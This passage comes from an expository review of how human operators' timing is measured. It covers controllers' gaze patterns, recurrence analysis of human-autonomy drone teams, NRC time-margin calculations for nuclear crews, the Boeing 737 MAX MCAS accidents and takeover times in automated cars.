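With a window of three steps, the eight-step log has ten windows, including those that overlap only its beginning or end. A followed by A occurs once, but two windows contain it, so its support is 20%. Support therefore measures how much of the recording lies near a pattern, not how many times the pattern occurs, and it rises with the width of the window.

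They tried the method on eye-tracking data from air traffic controllers in a tower simulator. An instructor had divided the controllers' view into 24 areas. For one landing, the researchers used windows of 100 seconds and allowed at most 10 seconds between events in a pattern. They began with a minimum support of 30%, lowered it to 10%, and picked out three patterns:

- Early in the landing, the controller looked from the radar to the weather display.
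- Once the aircraft was in sight, the controller looked at the approach area and then along the runway.
- After touchdown, the controller looked at the aircraft parking area and then followed the aircraft along the runway.

These match scan patterns that instructors had already described. That is a reasonable first test, but the example does not show that the method can find patterns instructors have missed. The three patterns also belong to different phases, so the controller's scanning changed during the landing. A single support value for the whole landing would hide this change, and the researchers could see it only because their display also showed when each pattern occurred.

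The method needs the order of events, but it needs exact times only to apply the window and the limit on gaps. It cannot find a pattern longer than the window, and it treats the same glances in a different order as a different pattern. Vrotsou and Nordman acknowledge that this sensitivity to order is a weakness in air traffic control, where controllers do not have to scan in a strict order.

### Measuring returns to earlier states

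Recurrence analysis measures how often a system returns to an earlier state, and whether it then repeats what it did before. The analyst compares every step with every later step. The eight-step log has 28 such pairs:

| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Matches | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Longest unbroken run of matches | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

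Twelve of the 28 pairs match, a recurrence rate of 43%. The four matches at a distance of three steps form an unbroken run because the cycle of proposal, check and approval repeats. Determinism is the share of matches that belong to such runs, here 4 out of 12, or 33%. The length of the longest run, here four steps, is a measure of stability. A recurrence plot has the sequence along both axes and a mark for every match, so runs appear as diagonal lines.

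Researchers first used the method on measurements taken at regular intervals, such as heart rate. A variant uses only the order of events. The method does not require a stationary process, but a single percentage for a whole recording averages calm and hectic periods together. Analysts can avoid this by calculating the measures in a moving window. David and colleagues advise matching the window's width to how quickly the interaction changes.

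Entropy, a related measure, indicates how varied the states in a window are:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each state's share of the window. The first four steps of the log, A H H A, have an entropy of 1 bit, and the last two, A A, have an entropy of 0. Entropy ignores order, so A A H H also has an entropy of 1 bit. High entropy therefore means variety, not necessarily disorder. David and colleagues say a robust analysis needs at least 1,000 data values.

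### Teams with a synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Jamie Gorman, Nathan McNeese and their colleagues have used these measures in a series of experiments on human-AI teams. Three team members operate a simulated drone in 40-minute missions and communicate by text chat. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies, and the photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground. The pilot is either a person or a computer program called a synthetic pilot.

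*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) compares ten teams with a synthetic pilot, ten with an ordinary participant as pilot, and ten with an expert pilot who followed a coordination script. Coordination was rigid in the teams with the synthetic pilot and unstable in those with an ordinary participant. Teams with the expert fell in between, a condition the researchers call metastable, and performed best. The researchers concluded that teams do best when their coordination is neither too rigid nor too loose. However, the expert was also a better pilot, which could explain both the coordination and the performance.

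Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied what happens in 22 teams when technology fails. Each team had two participants who believed that the pilot was an AI, but the pilot was a trained experimenter with a script and a restricted vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions, and each one after the first included two kinds of failure. In a display failure, a team member lost information from the screen. In a pilot failure, the supposed AI misunderstood its teammates or flew on too early.

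For every minute, the researchers noted whether each member had sent a message. They then looked for pairs of minutes in which all three members repeated their own earlier behaviour, whether writing or staying silent. This is called joint recurrence. Because silence counts as behaviour, a team in which nobody writes can appear highly predictable.

The recurrence measures accounted for 28% of the variation in how often teams recovered from pilot failures, and 11% for display failures. Teams with more predictable communication recovered from more pilot failures. For display failures, a moderate level of predictability worked best, and long stable runs were associated with fewer recoveries. The best pattern therefore depends on the type of failure, and more flexibility is not always better.

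The experiment's design partly produced the first of these results. When the pilot misunderstood an instruction, the script required a human to repeat the information until the pilot got it right. Teams that did this recovered, and their communication became more regular. The researchers averaged the measures over whole sessions, so the results cannot show whether a pattern came before a recovery. The reported statistics imply 88 observations, apparently two participants in two sessions for each of the 22 teams. The analysis treated these observations as independent although teammates shared the same team scores, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

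Demir and colleagues also compared a team that recovered from every failure in the last mission with one that recovered only from the display failure. Determinism was 56% in the first team and 51% in the second. The record of who sent messages was more informative, because it showed that the second team's navigator sent none during the pilot failure.

Grimm, Gorman and colleagues measured the timing of a team's response more closely in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*. They built on a method from Gorman, Demir and colleagues, in *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, which covers the aircraft and its controls as well as communication. Every second, they combined 39 signals into one state, and calculated entropy over a moving 120-second window. They interpreted a rise in entropy as the team reorganising, and measured how long entropy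 took after a failure to reach an unusual level, peak and return to normal.

Their first experiment seems to use the same 22 teams, since the design and participants' details match, so it is not independent confirmation. Entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight, and highest during pilot failures. The increase was about the same in strong and weak teams. After pilot failures, teams whose aircraft signals reorganised sooner photographed the target more efficiently, with correlations of about −0.33, so timing accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation.

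This was the strongest of 192 correlations, 32 of which reached the usual threshold for significance. Chance would produce about ten if the tests were independent, but they were not, because the three times came from the same curve. *Exploring Dynamic Influences on Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, which uses entropy to predict trust, reports a similar problem. Some parts of the system overlapped so much that the researchers had to combine them.

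The second experiment had 30 teams and added more complicated failures. When a display failure and a pilot failure occurred together, teams that reorganised their communication faster also tended to take photographs more efficiently, with correlations of −0.52. The aircraft signals had a similar link to overall performance during a simulated cyberattack. When the researchers cut off the photographer's messages to the pilot, they found no significant correlation. The earlier result for pilot failures did not recur, and this time slower reorganisation went with better overall mission scores. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this score may be too broad, since it covers the whole mission.

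The times should be interpreted with caution. Each entropy value summarises two minutes, while many failures lasted only five to seven minutes. The researchers also set the threshold for an unusual level from each failure's own data, so that every failure would yield all three times. Even a team that never solved the problem therefore has a time for its return to normal. No one could use this threshold during a live mission, because it is known only once the failure is over.

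None of these measures shows who held control. The record of messages can be the same whether a navigator repeats the correct altitude until the pilot obeys or merely acknowledges the pilot's own choice, and in both cases the aircraft climbs and its signals change. An analyst has to read the messages to establish whose decision took effect. The synthetic pilot was also so limited that participants needed a written guide to communicate with it. The rigid coordination in these teams may not carry over to teams with current AI, which understands ordinary language.

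### From patterns back to events

The runway incursion at Arlanda shows a similar difficulty in interpreting patterns. During a departure, a controller normally scans the runway repeatedly. Nylin and colleagues point out that in mined gaze data the incursion would at first appear only as a break in this pattern. A harmless radio call could cause the same break, and an aircraft could enter the runway while the controller was scanning regularly. Mining also puts all the traffic into one sequence, so work on another aircraft interrupts the pattern.

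The events that matter most in safety work are rare, and Vrotsou, Johansson and Cooper warn in *ActiviTree* that searches based on frequency often overlook important but uncommon sequences. An analyst can instead start from a critical event, such as the controller stopping the take-off, and search for what led up to it. The analyst then needs to look for the same sequence in cases where nothing went wrong, because a sequence that also comes before most ordinary departures does little to explain the stopped take-off.

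Nylin and colleagues propose two ways to combine mining with hand-coded scores. In the first, the analyst adds joints to the automatic record, so that a series of glances might also include the decision to cancel a take-off. In the second, the analyst draws scores for several similar episodes, such as runway incursions, and the computer searches them for shared ways of solving the problem.

They had not yet tested either idea. The second looks more practical because analysts would score only short episodes. But if one analyst records a decision before an action and another records it afterwards, the computer will count one strategy as two.

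The right level of detail can also vary within a single pattern. Wu (2026) built a prototype, SCOPE, that lets an analyst change the level of detail in one part of a pattern without changing the rest. An analyst could keep "runway scan" as one event for most of a recording and split it into separate glances just before an incursion. The prototype is not designed for very large data sets or live use.

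## Calculating whether the operator has enough time

A timeline shows when an operator acted, but not whether the operator had enough time to act well. To judge that, an analyst compares the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the first usable sign of a problem until action would come too late. The time required includes the time for the operator to notice the sign, evaluate the situation, select a response and act, and for the process to respond.

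In the motorway episode, the driver was reading, so her first usable sign was the takeover request at 1.5 seconds rather than the cones. From there, the times are:

| Part | What happened | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Driver hears the request and looks up | 1.5 |
| Evaluating and selecting | Driver takes in the road and decides to brake | 2.5 |
| Acting | Driver brakes, then waits for the van to pass | 2.0 |
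| Process response | Car moves into the next lane | 3.0 |
| Time required | | 9.0 |

Because she braked, she had about 11.5 seconds available, which left 2.5 seconds to spare. The times do not show when evaluating ended and selecting began.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to include the process response by measuring the time required until the plant reaches the condition that counts as success. If operators have to bring the pressure below a certain value, the time required includes the time the pressure takes to fall.

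### Time to evaluate and time to select

Evaluating and selecting are central to Hollnagel's contextual control model, which also contains the four control modes. Time to evaluate is how long a person needs to work out what is happening, and time to select is how long they need to choose a response. Whether these times are long or short depends on the time available. Hollnagel objected that most models of operators described information processing in the head but left out the fact that thinking takes time, during which the process being controlled continues.

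He also argued that time and control are so closely linked that losing one can lead to losing the other. An operator who is short of time may end the evaluation too early and act on a mistaken understanding of the situation. The action then fails or causes a new problem, and correcting it takes time the operator does not have. This cycle can also begin with a loss of control, because someone who has lost track of the process needs longer to make sense of the next event. A wrong estimate of the time available can also do harm if an operator with several minutes left rushes as though they had seconds.

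The model explains why a small delay can grow, but it contains no durations. To find out whether ten seconds is enough for a particular task, an analyst has to measure or estimate how long each part takes.

### Time margins in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers do this as part of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at actions on which safety depends. In its 2012 guidance on fires, the NRC gives the calculation as:

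time available = system time window − delay

time required = cognition time + execution time

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required

| Term | What it covers | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System time window | From the start of the event until the action no longer helps, for example because the reactor core is damaged | Calculations of heat and flow in the plant |
| Delay | From the start of the event until operators acknowledge the cue to act | The same calculations, or the time crews take to reach a step in a procedure |
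| Cognition time | Detecting, diagnosing and deciding | Observation of crews in a simulator |
| Execution time | Travelling, fetching tools, putting on protective gear and operating equipment | Walk-throughs, interviews and timed training tasks |

If the time required exceeds the time available, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1.

The result can depend on which estimate is used for each term. In an example from the same guidance, the quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but others need up to 35, and all 65 crews on record have finished within that time. The NRC tells analysts to use 35. If the plant allowed 40 minutes and diagnosis took no time, the margin would be 100% using 20 minutes but only 14% using 35. With 270 minutes available, the margin would be ample using either estimate.

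A positive margin shows only that someone can do the job in time. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) distinguishes a feasible action, which a crew can complete in the time available, from a reliable one, which different crews can complete repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts would make an action feasible but not necessarily reliable.

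The NRC asked a panel of six experts to estimate how much extra time operators need to complete a task reliably. The panel imagined a fire that threatened a plant's cooling system and required two operators to go to separate rooms, cut the power to some valves and close another by hand. They assumed a crew had demonstrated this in 24 minutes. Each expert then added time for factors a demonstration would leave out, such as water on the floor, radio trouble and differences between people. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes and averaged about 34. They disagreed most about closing the valve by hand, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration and between 5 and 14 in their estimates.

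The time increased from 32 minutes to between 43 and 60 in a harder version where the fire had already closed three valves. The panel concluded that a plant should have at least twice the demonstrated time available, a margin of 100%, which also leaves some time to correct mistakes.

This factor of two comes from the judgement of a few people who worked through a small number of hypothetical fires. The NRC wanted the factor for a regulation it later abandoned. It published the factor as an example of how to think about the problem and warned against applying it everywhere. The need for some margin has better support. In its reply to comments on the report, the NRC said that the uncertainties "genuinely exist" and are not artefacts of the analysis. The report also mentions evidence that operators can underestimate how long they will take, so interviews alone are a weak basis for a time estimate.

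### Leaving the first minutes to automation

Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to failures that develop too fast for people to handle, but someone has to decide which failures those are. The NRC's *Issue 27* records that reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures had raised the question of which safety actions must be automatic and which an operator may perform. The American Nuclear Society set up a working group to draft an answer. According to the NRC, the group knew it lacked adequate data on response times but thought designers and regulators needed guidelines anyway.

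An earlier edition of the resulting standard specifies how much time a design must leave before a safety analysis may take credit for, or rely on, an operator's action. Until then, the analyst assumes that the operator does nothing. If the plant would not be safe under that assumption, the American Nuclear Society requires an automatic action or a change in the design. Automation therefore has control by default in the first minutes. The operator may still step in, but the plant must be safe without the operator's action. The society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) has a broader scope and covers how a plant identifies, calculates, validates and tracks every manual action with a time limit.

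Such a rule must also define when the clock starts. A draft paper about relying on manual action as a backup used limits of 30 and 15 minutes. In January 2008, a reviewer asked beside each limit whether the minutes ran from the start of the event or from its first indication (NRC, 2008). If the first indication is an alarm ten minutes into the event, a 15-minute limit could give the operator either 5 or 15 minutes to act.

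The NRC's own definitions similarly differ on when the clock starts. Suppose that an alarm sounds 20 minutes before the deadline, and that the crew needs 3 minutes to acknowledge it and 7 more to finish the job. Under the 2012 definition, the 3 minutes reduce the time available to 17 minutes, the time required is 7 minutes, and the margin is 143%. Under the 2007 definition, the clock starts at the alarm, so the time available is 20 minutes, the time required is 10 minutes, and the margin is 100%. The crew has 10 minutes to spare in both cases, so anyone comparing margins should check the starting point first.

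The calculation is also harder because experienced operators may start before the alarm. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, gives the example of a reactor losing coolant. Operators know that the first supply of cooling water will run out, and training has prepared them to switch to another source. Analysts who start timing at the low-water alarm ignore this preparation, but starting at the leak means assuming that the operators worked on the switch from the beginning.

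### Why averages mislead

Suppose that a design gives operators a budget of 5 seconds, and that their response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, while the times themselves bunch together at the short end and have a long tail of slow responses. The mean is:

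3 × e^(0.5² ÷ 2) ≈ 3.4 seconds

Judged by the mean, operators have a comfortable margin of 47%. The share of responses that miss a budget of B seconds is:

share too late = 1 − Φ(ln(B ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Budget (seconds) | Share too late |
|---|---|
| 3.4 (the mean) | 40% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 7 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.06% |

About one response in seven takes longer than the 5-second budget. The designer would have to allow 6.8 seconds to reduce this to one in 20, and 9.6 seconds to reduce it to one in 100. These slow responses are also the hardest to measure, since a trial with 20 participants will include only about one person from the slowest 5%.

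The numbers in the example above are invented, but the lognormal shape is realistic. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared four distributions with the recorded completion times of nuclear crews and found that the lognormal fitted best. The NRC recommends it for this reason, and notes that a small number of crews often take much longer than the rest. In one worked case, with 60 seconds available in a confined space, the NRC used a normal distribution instead. The choice matters most for the slowest responses. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the example would put only about 0.01% of responses beyond 10 seconds, instead of 0.8%.

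In *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) warn that a single figure for the time required, whether the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile, can hide risk. They recommend using full distributions for both the time required and the time available. In the example, if the time available is 4 seconds in half of cases and 6 seconds in the other half, the average is still 5 seconds, but the share of late responses rises from 15% to 18%.

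A distribution can also give false confidence. With 30 seconds available, the formula predicts two late responses in a million, although far more operators than that might be asleep, out of the room or convinced that the alarm is false. Dougherty made this criticism of the nuclear industry's time-reliability curves, which plot the chance of failure against the time available. Once the time available is more than three to five times the typical response time, the predicted failure rate becomes too low to be credible. Some analysts therefore refused to go below one in 100,000, or ended the curve after an hour or two. The curves also fail for very short times, where they predict that operators will rarely complete even a simple check that they make immediately after every reactor shutdown. A curve based on time alone leaves out the rest of the context in which people act.

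### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people. Both had a new automatic function, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and on both flights its readings were wrong.

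The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing had assumed about pilots with what the flight recorders showed. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the resulting movement and take "immediate action" to trim the aircraft (adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the controls). It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim. The guidance that the NTSB quotes does not define "immediate" in seconds, so it is difficult to test whether pilots would act soon enough.

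Boeing did try the failure on pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB describes three flights, including one that the Lion Air aircraft completed with a different crew just before its accident:

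| | Previous Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Alerts | Stick shaker, speed and altitude | Stick shaker, speed and altitude | The same, and a master caution |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's response | Countered several movements, then switched off the electric trim | Countered more than 20 movements in 6 minutes, the last few only partly | Countered the first partly and the second fully, then apparently switched off the electric trim |
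| Outcome | Landed | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The Ethiopian captain first trimmed the nose up about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, though he may already have been pulling on the column. The Lion Air crew trimmed against the automation at least once every 18 seconds or so. Both crews noticed the nose dropping and acted on it. Boeing's assumption failed mainly in evaluating and selecting, the two parts between noticing and acting.

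Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser from continuous movement, but here the stabiliser moved in bursts. Pilots could stop the movement with a switch, but it started again five seconds after they let go. The other alerts indicated different problems, and the crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, two of which concerned the speed and altitude readings. The simulator tests had therefore involved an easier task than the one these pilots faced. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' response.

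The process response also mattered. After the first accident, the FAA told crews to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew seem to have switched it off, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief uses of the electric trim, which suggests someone had switched it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again.

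In the NRC's terms, one safe landing in three flights suggests that the task was feasible but not reliable. The comparison is rough, because the sensor error was much larger on the Ethiopian flight and the crews had different information. The NTSB worked from preliminary reports and acknowledged that design, training and experience all affect how pilots respond. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots.

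### When operators change the time they need

One objection to all these calculations is that the time required is not fixed. Under pressure, people work faster, skip checks or settle for a quicker response. Feigh and Pritchett, writing about airline operations, cite earlier studies in which time constraints strongly influenced how people made decisions. Operators can also extend the time available, as the driver did by braking.

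Dougherty describes a case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in which a calculation based on the written procedure would have given the wrong answer. The procedure required a step that no plant had ever carried out. The operators held back because they were already working on a solution that would make the step unnecessary. Their solution worked, but only after the point at which the procedure required the step. The regulator treated this as a violation and kept the plant shut for 14 months. The company later rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done.

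One reply is that haste has a price, which analysts can count separately. In IDHEAS-ECA, its newer method for human reliability analysis, the NRC calculates the chance of being late as though people worked at their normal pace. It treats time pressure as something that makes a wrong response more likely, and combines the two:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of being late) × (1 − chance of a wrong response)

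Returning to the 5-second budget, suppose that people who hurry take a fifth less time but make five times as many errors:

| | Late | Wrong response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 15% | 2% | 17% |
| Hurrying | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| NRC method | 15% | 10% | 24% |

With these invented error rates, hurrying barely reduces failures. If errors rose only to 5%, hurrying would reduce failures to 12%, so the objection is strong when people can speed up without making many more mistakes. The NRC method gives the highest figure because it includes the extra errors caused by haste but not the time saved. That is a cautious choice for a safety analysis, but it could mislead an investigator who wants to know what a particular crew could have done.

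Designers still have a good reason to use the normal pace. The NRC's 2007 report says that the time available should leave room to recover from an initial slip. A design that works only when operators hurry leaves no time for that recovery. If even the fastest crews cannot finish in time, the designer has to automate the action, provide an earlier warning or slow the process down.

Actions that gain time also take time, as the driver's delay before braking shows. An analyst can calculate the time for such an action separately, then work out the new deadline for the main action. The operator also has to know which action gained the time, so as not to undo it. The crew of Lion Air 610 extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it works only when the flaps are fully retracted. When they retracted the flaps, the nose-down movements resumed.

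## Measuring how long a handover takes

An analyst can add up the time an operator needs only if someone has measured how long each part takes. Researchers have timed handovers most often in automated cars. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car sounds a takeover request.

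### Where the clock starts and stops

A takeover has several stages. The driver notices the request, looks at the road, grips the wheel, makes a first steering or braking input, steadies the car and regains a picture of the surrounding traffic. The stages overlap, and drivers often act before the picture is complete. In the motorway episode, the request sounded at 1.5 seconds, which gives these times:

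| End point | Second in the episode | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| First braking input | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| First steering input | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Driver controls the steering | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Lane change complete | 10.5 | 9.0 |

This handover took from 1.5 to 9 seconds, depending on which end point is used. Restored awareness has no row in the table because no movement of the controls marks it. The driver cannot have been fully aware of the traffic 5 seconds after the request, since she then steered towards the van.

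The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure to the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel or a button press. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually when the wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. Liang and colleagues chose the second, partly because drivers return their hands to the wheel about equally fast in very different situations, apparently by reflex. A study that measures only to that point can therefore miss the effect of a harder decision.

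Even the first deliberate input comes well before the driver has finished taking over. Tanshi and Söffker (2022), in *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, point out that it does not show whether the driver has completed the manoeuvre the situation requires. They cite a study that timed a list of actions, including glances at the road, mirror and speedometer. By their account, 90% of drivers needed more than 8 seconds for most of the list. Most drivers dealt with the driving first and put off actions that would have helped them understand the traffic, such as checking the mirror.

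The start of the measurement can be just as unclear. If an obstacle comes into view before the request sounds, nobody can tell which of the two the driver reacted to. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) excluded 16 papers and reports from their review, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, for this reason. The same criterion would exclude the motorway episode, because the cones appeared 1.5 seconds before the request.

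### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which reported 520 mean takeover times. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked participants to do. In one study with a mean of 0.87 seconds, participants had to brake as soon as they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. In the study with the longest mean, the car gave participants a 60-second countdown.

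To find out what makes takeovers faster or slower, the researchers analysed the data in three ways:

- They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a handheld device. Since little else differs between the two, the comparison can show cause and effect, but each one rests on only 4 to 17 studies.
- They correlated the 520 means with 18 features of the experiments. This uses far more data, but the features tend to occur together. For example, situations that required a complex response had shorter takeover times, probably because they were also more urgent.
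- They fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant and allows for some studies being slower overall.

The model works with the logarithm of the takeover time, so the effects multiply:

mean takeover time = e^(1.062 + sum of effects)

The most common conditions were level 3 automation (+0.285), a request with sound (−0.213), a visual task such as reading (+0.098) and high urgency (−0.466). They add up to 0.766 with the constant, and e^0.766 is 2.15 seconds. A handheld device adds 0.231, which multiplies the time by 1.26 and brings it to 2.71 seconds. The table compares the model's estimates, relative to 2.15 seconds, with the differences found within experiments:

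| Change | Within experiments (seconds) | Model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| More time, or lower urgency | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Handheld device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Traffic that the driver must consider | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Sound in the request, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 | −0.51 |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 | −0.35 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | Not included |
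| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 | Not included |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 | Not included |

The within-experiment figures for traffic, sound, vibration, anticipation and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. Both columns show the same direction for every effect they share, but some of the sizes differ. For handheld devices, the gap is partly because the model's figure is for an urgent situation. Without urgency, the same device adds about 0.9 seconds, because the model multiplies the handover time and that time is longer.

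Holding a phone or tablet slows drivers' takeovers mainly because they have to put the device down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues report in another study that these movements take longer than perceiving and understanding the takeover request. They therefore recommend banning handheld tasks wherever takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

Age had no consistent effect, although older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. One explanation is that takeover time depends heavily on how soon drivers want to act. Older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't need to. They may also be less absorbed in whatever else they are doing. But in one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, where drivers were reading and had plenty of time, the older group took 4.3 seconds on average and the younger group took 3.6.

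### What the averages leave out

Most takeover studies report little about the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a condition that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. If a designer extends the time budget only by the difference in means, more drivers will be late than before. The designer needs the percentile calculation from the previous section instead.

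Mean takeover times leave out some of the slowest drivers, because a participant who never responds has no time to report. Suppose that 20 people have 8 seconds each to take over, that 18 respond after 3 seconds on average, and that two do not respond. The study reports a mean of 3 seconds. Counting the other two at 8 seconds would raise the mean to 3.5, which would still be too low because they had not responded by then. The number of people who failed to respond is more useful to a designer than either mean.

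Practice also makes the published times shorter than an ordinary driver's would be. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. Someone who has owned a car for months without a takeover request is more like a participant in the first trial. Tanshi and Söffker cite an experiment with a time budget of 8 seconds in which the first takeover took 9 seconds on average.

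The features that researchers recorded do not fully explain the differences in handover time. Almost four-fifths of the variance left unexplained by Zhang and colleagues' model lay between studies rather than between conditions within a study. Speed, the loudness of the request and the driver's tiredness are possible causes, but many papers did not report them. The mean handover time from another experiment can therefore be far from the right figure for a designer's new car, even when the two situations look alike.

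### Designing the request

Research on alerts shows most clearly that a visual signal alone is not enough. A driver looking at a phone may miss a dashboard light or not take it as urgent. The driver can hear a sound while looking anywhere, and vibration in the seat or wheel works even when the driver is listening to something else.

Adding more signals brings smaller gains. Yoon and colleagues tested every combination of visual, auditory and vibrating requests, and Liang and colleagues list the results. For drivers on the phone, the mean time was 2.56 seconds with a visual signal only, 2.15 with a visual signal and vibration, and 2.22 with all three. The standard deviation in each condition was around a second, so times varied much more between drivers than between types of alert.

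In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, neither requests that indicate where the danger is nor lights at the edge of the driver's vision shortened takeover time. These alerts could still have benefits that takeover time does not measure. In the motorway episode, a signal on the side where the van was might not have made the driver brake sooner, but it could have kept her from steering towards the van. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that new kinds of alert will speed up takeovers only slightly, and that manufacturers would do better to train drivers and build sensors that detect hazards further ahead.

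### Why more time makes drivers slower

Takeover times are reliably longer when drivers have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala made for ordinary braking, between being able to react quickly and having a reason to. Drivers who have only 3 seconds grab the wheel, but those with time to spare check the mirrors and settle into a good position first. If they are right, longer takeover times are not a reason to keep budgets short.

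The driver's delay uses up only part of the extra time. Wu and colleagues tested four budgets in a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues include in their review. Subtracting the mean takeover time from each budget gives the time left for the manoeuvre:

| Time budget (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Time left (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.07 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 2.98 | 4.02 |
| 11 | 3.47 | 7.53 |
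| 15 | 3.08 | 11.92 |

When drivers had 7 seconds to take over instead of 3, they took almost a second longer to respond but still had three seconds more to steer or brake. Beyond 7 seconds, the takeover time hardly changed, so nearly all the extra time was left for the manoeuvre.

Takeover time on its own is clearly a poor measure of safety, because a fast takeover can also be a bad one. Several experiments found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A newer review of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, which the Greek road safety observatory NRSO summarises, links shorter takeover times to stronger acceleration forces, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. Urgent situations cause both quick reactions and crashes, so the two would go together even if responding quickly did no harm. The link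 therefore does not mean that telling drivers to slow down would prevent crashes.

Sekadakis and Yannis confirm that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, but the effect is small. Each extra second available lengthens a takeover by 1.8%, so 10 extra seconds would lengthen it by about a fifth. They also found that takeovers were 15% shorter with a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road.

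Their results conflict with the 2019 analysis on two other points. In their data, takeover times were 10.8% shorter for each step up in traffic volume, perhaps because drivers were more alert. Takeover times were 37% longer with urgent requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues found by all three methods that urgency made drivers faster. The two reviews may be measuring different things, since the earlier one graded the urgency of the situation, mostly by the time left before a collision. Its finding on urgency is better supported, because the effect also appears within single experiments that vary the time budget. The evidence on traffic is more limited on both sides, so a designer should test the case in question.

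### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Most experiments give every driver the same time budget, often 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared researchers' recommended budgets, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, with the takeover times they measured. In the ten studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended budget was on average 6 seconds longer. Liang and colleagues call this difference the takeover buffer and conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

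That conclusion depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tested. Six of the ten studies tested at least two budgets and recommended the longest. Two more tested a single budget and recommended that one or something longer. An experiment that finds 7 seconds better than 4 shows that 4 is too short, but not that 7 is enough. The 6-second buffer is therefore closer to a summary of common practice than to an optimum.

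Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed budget can suit everyone, and propose an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

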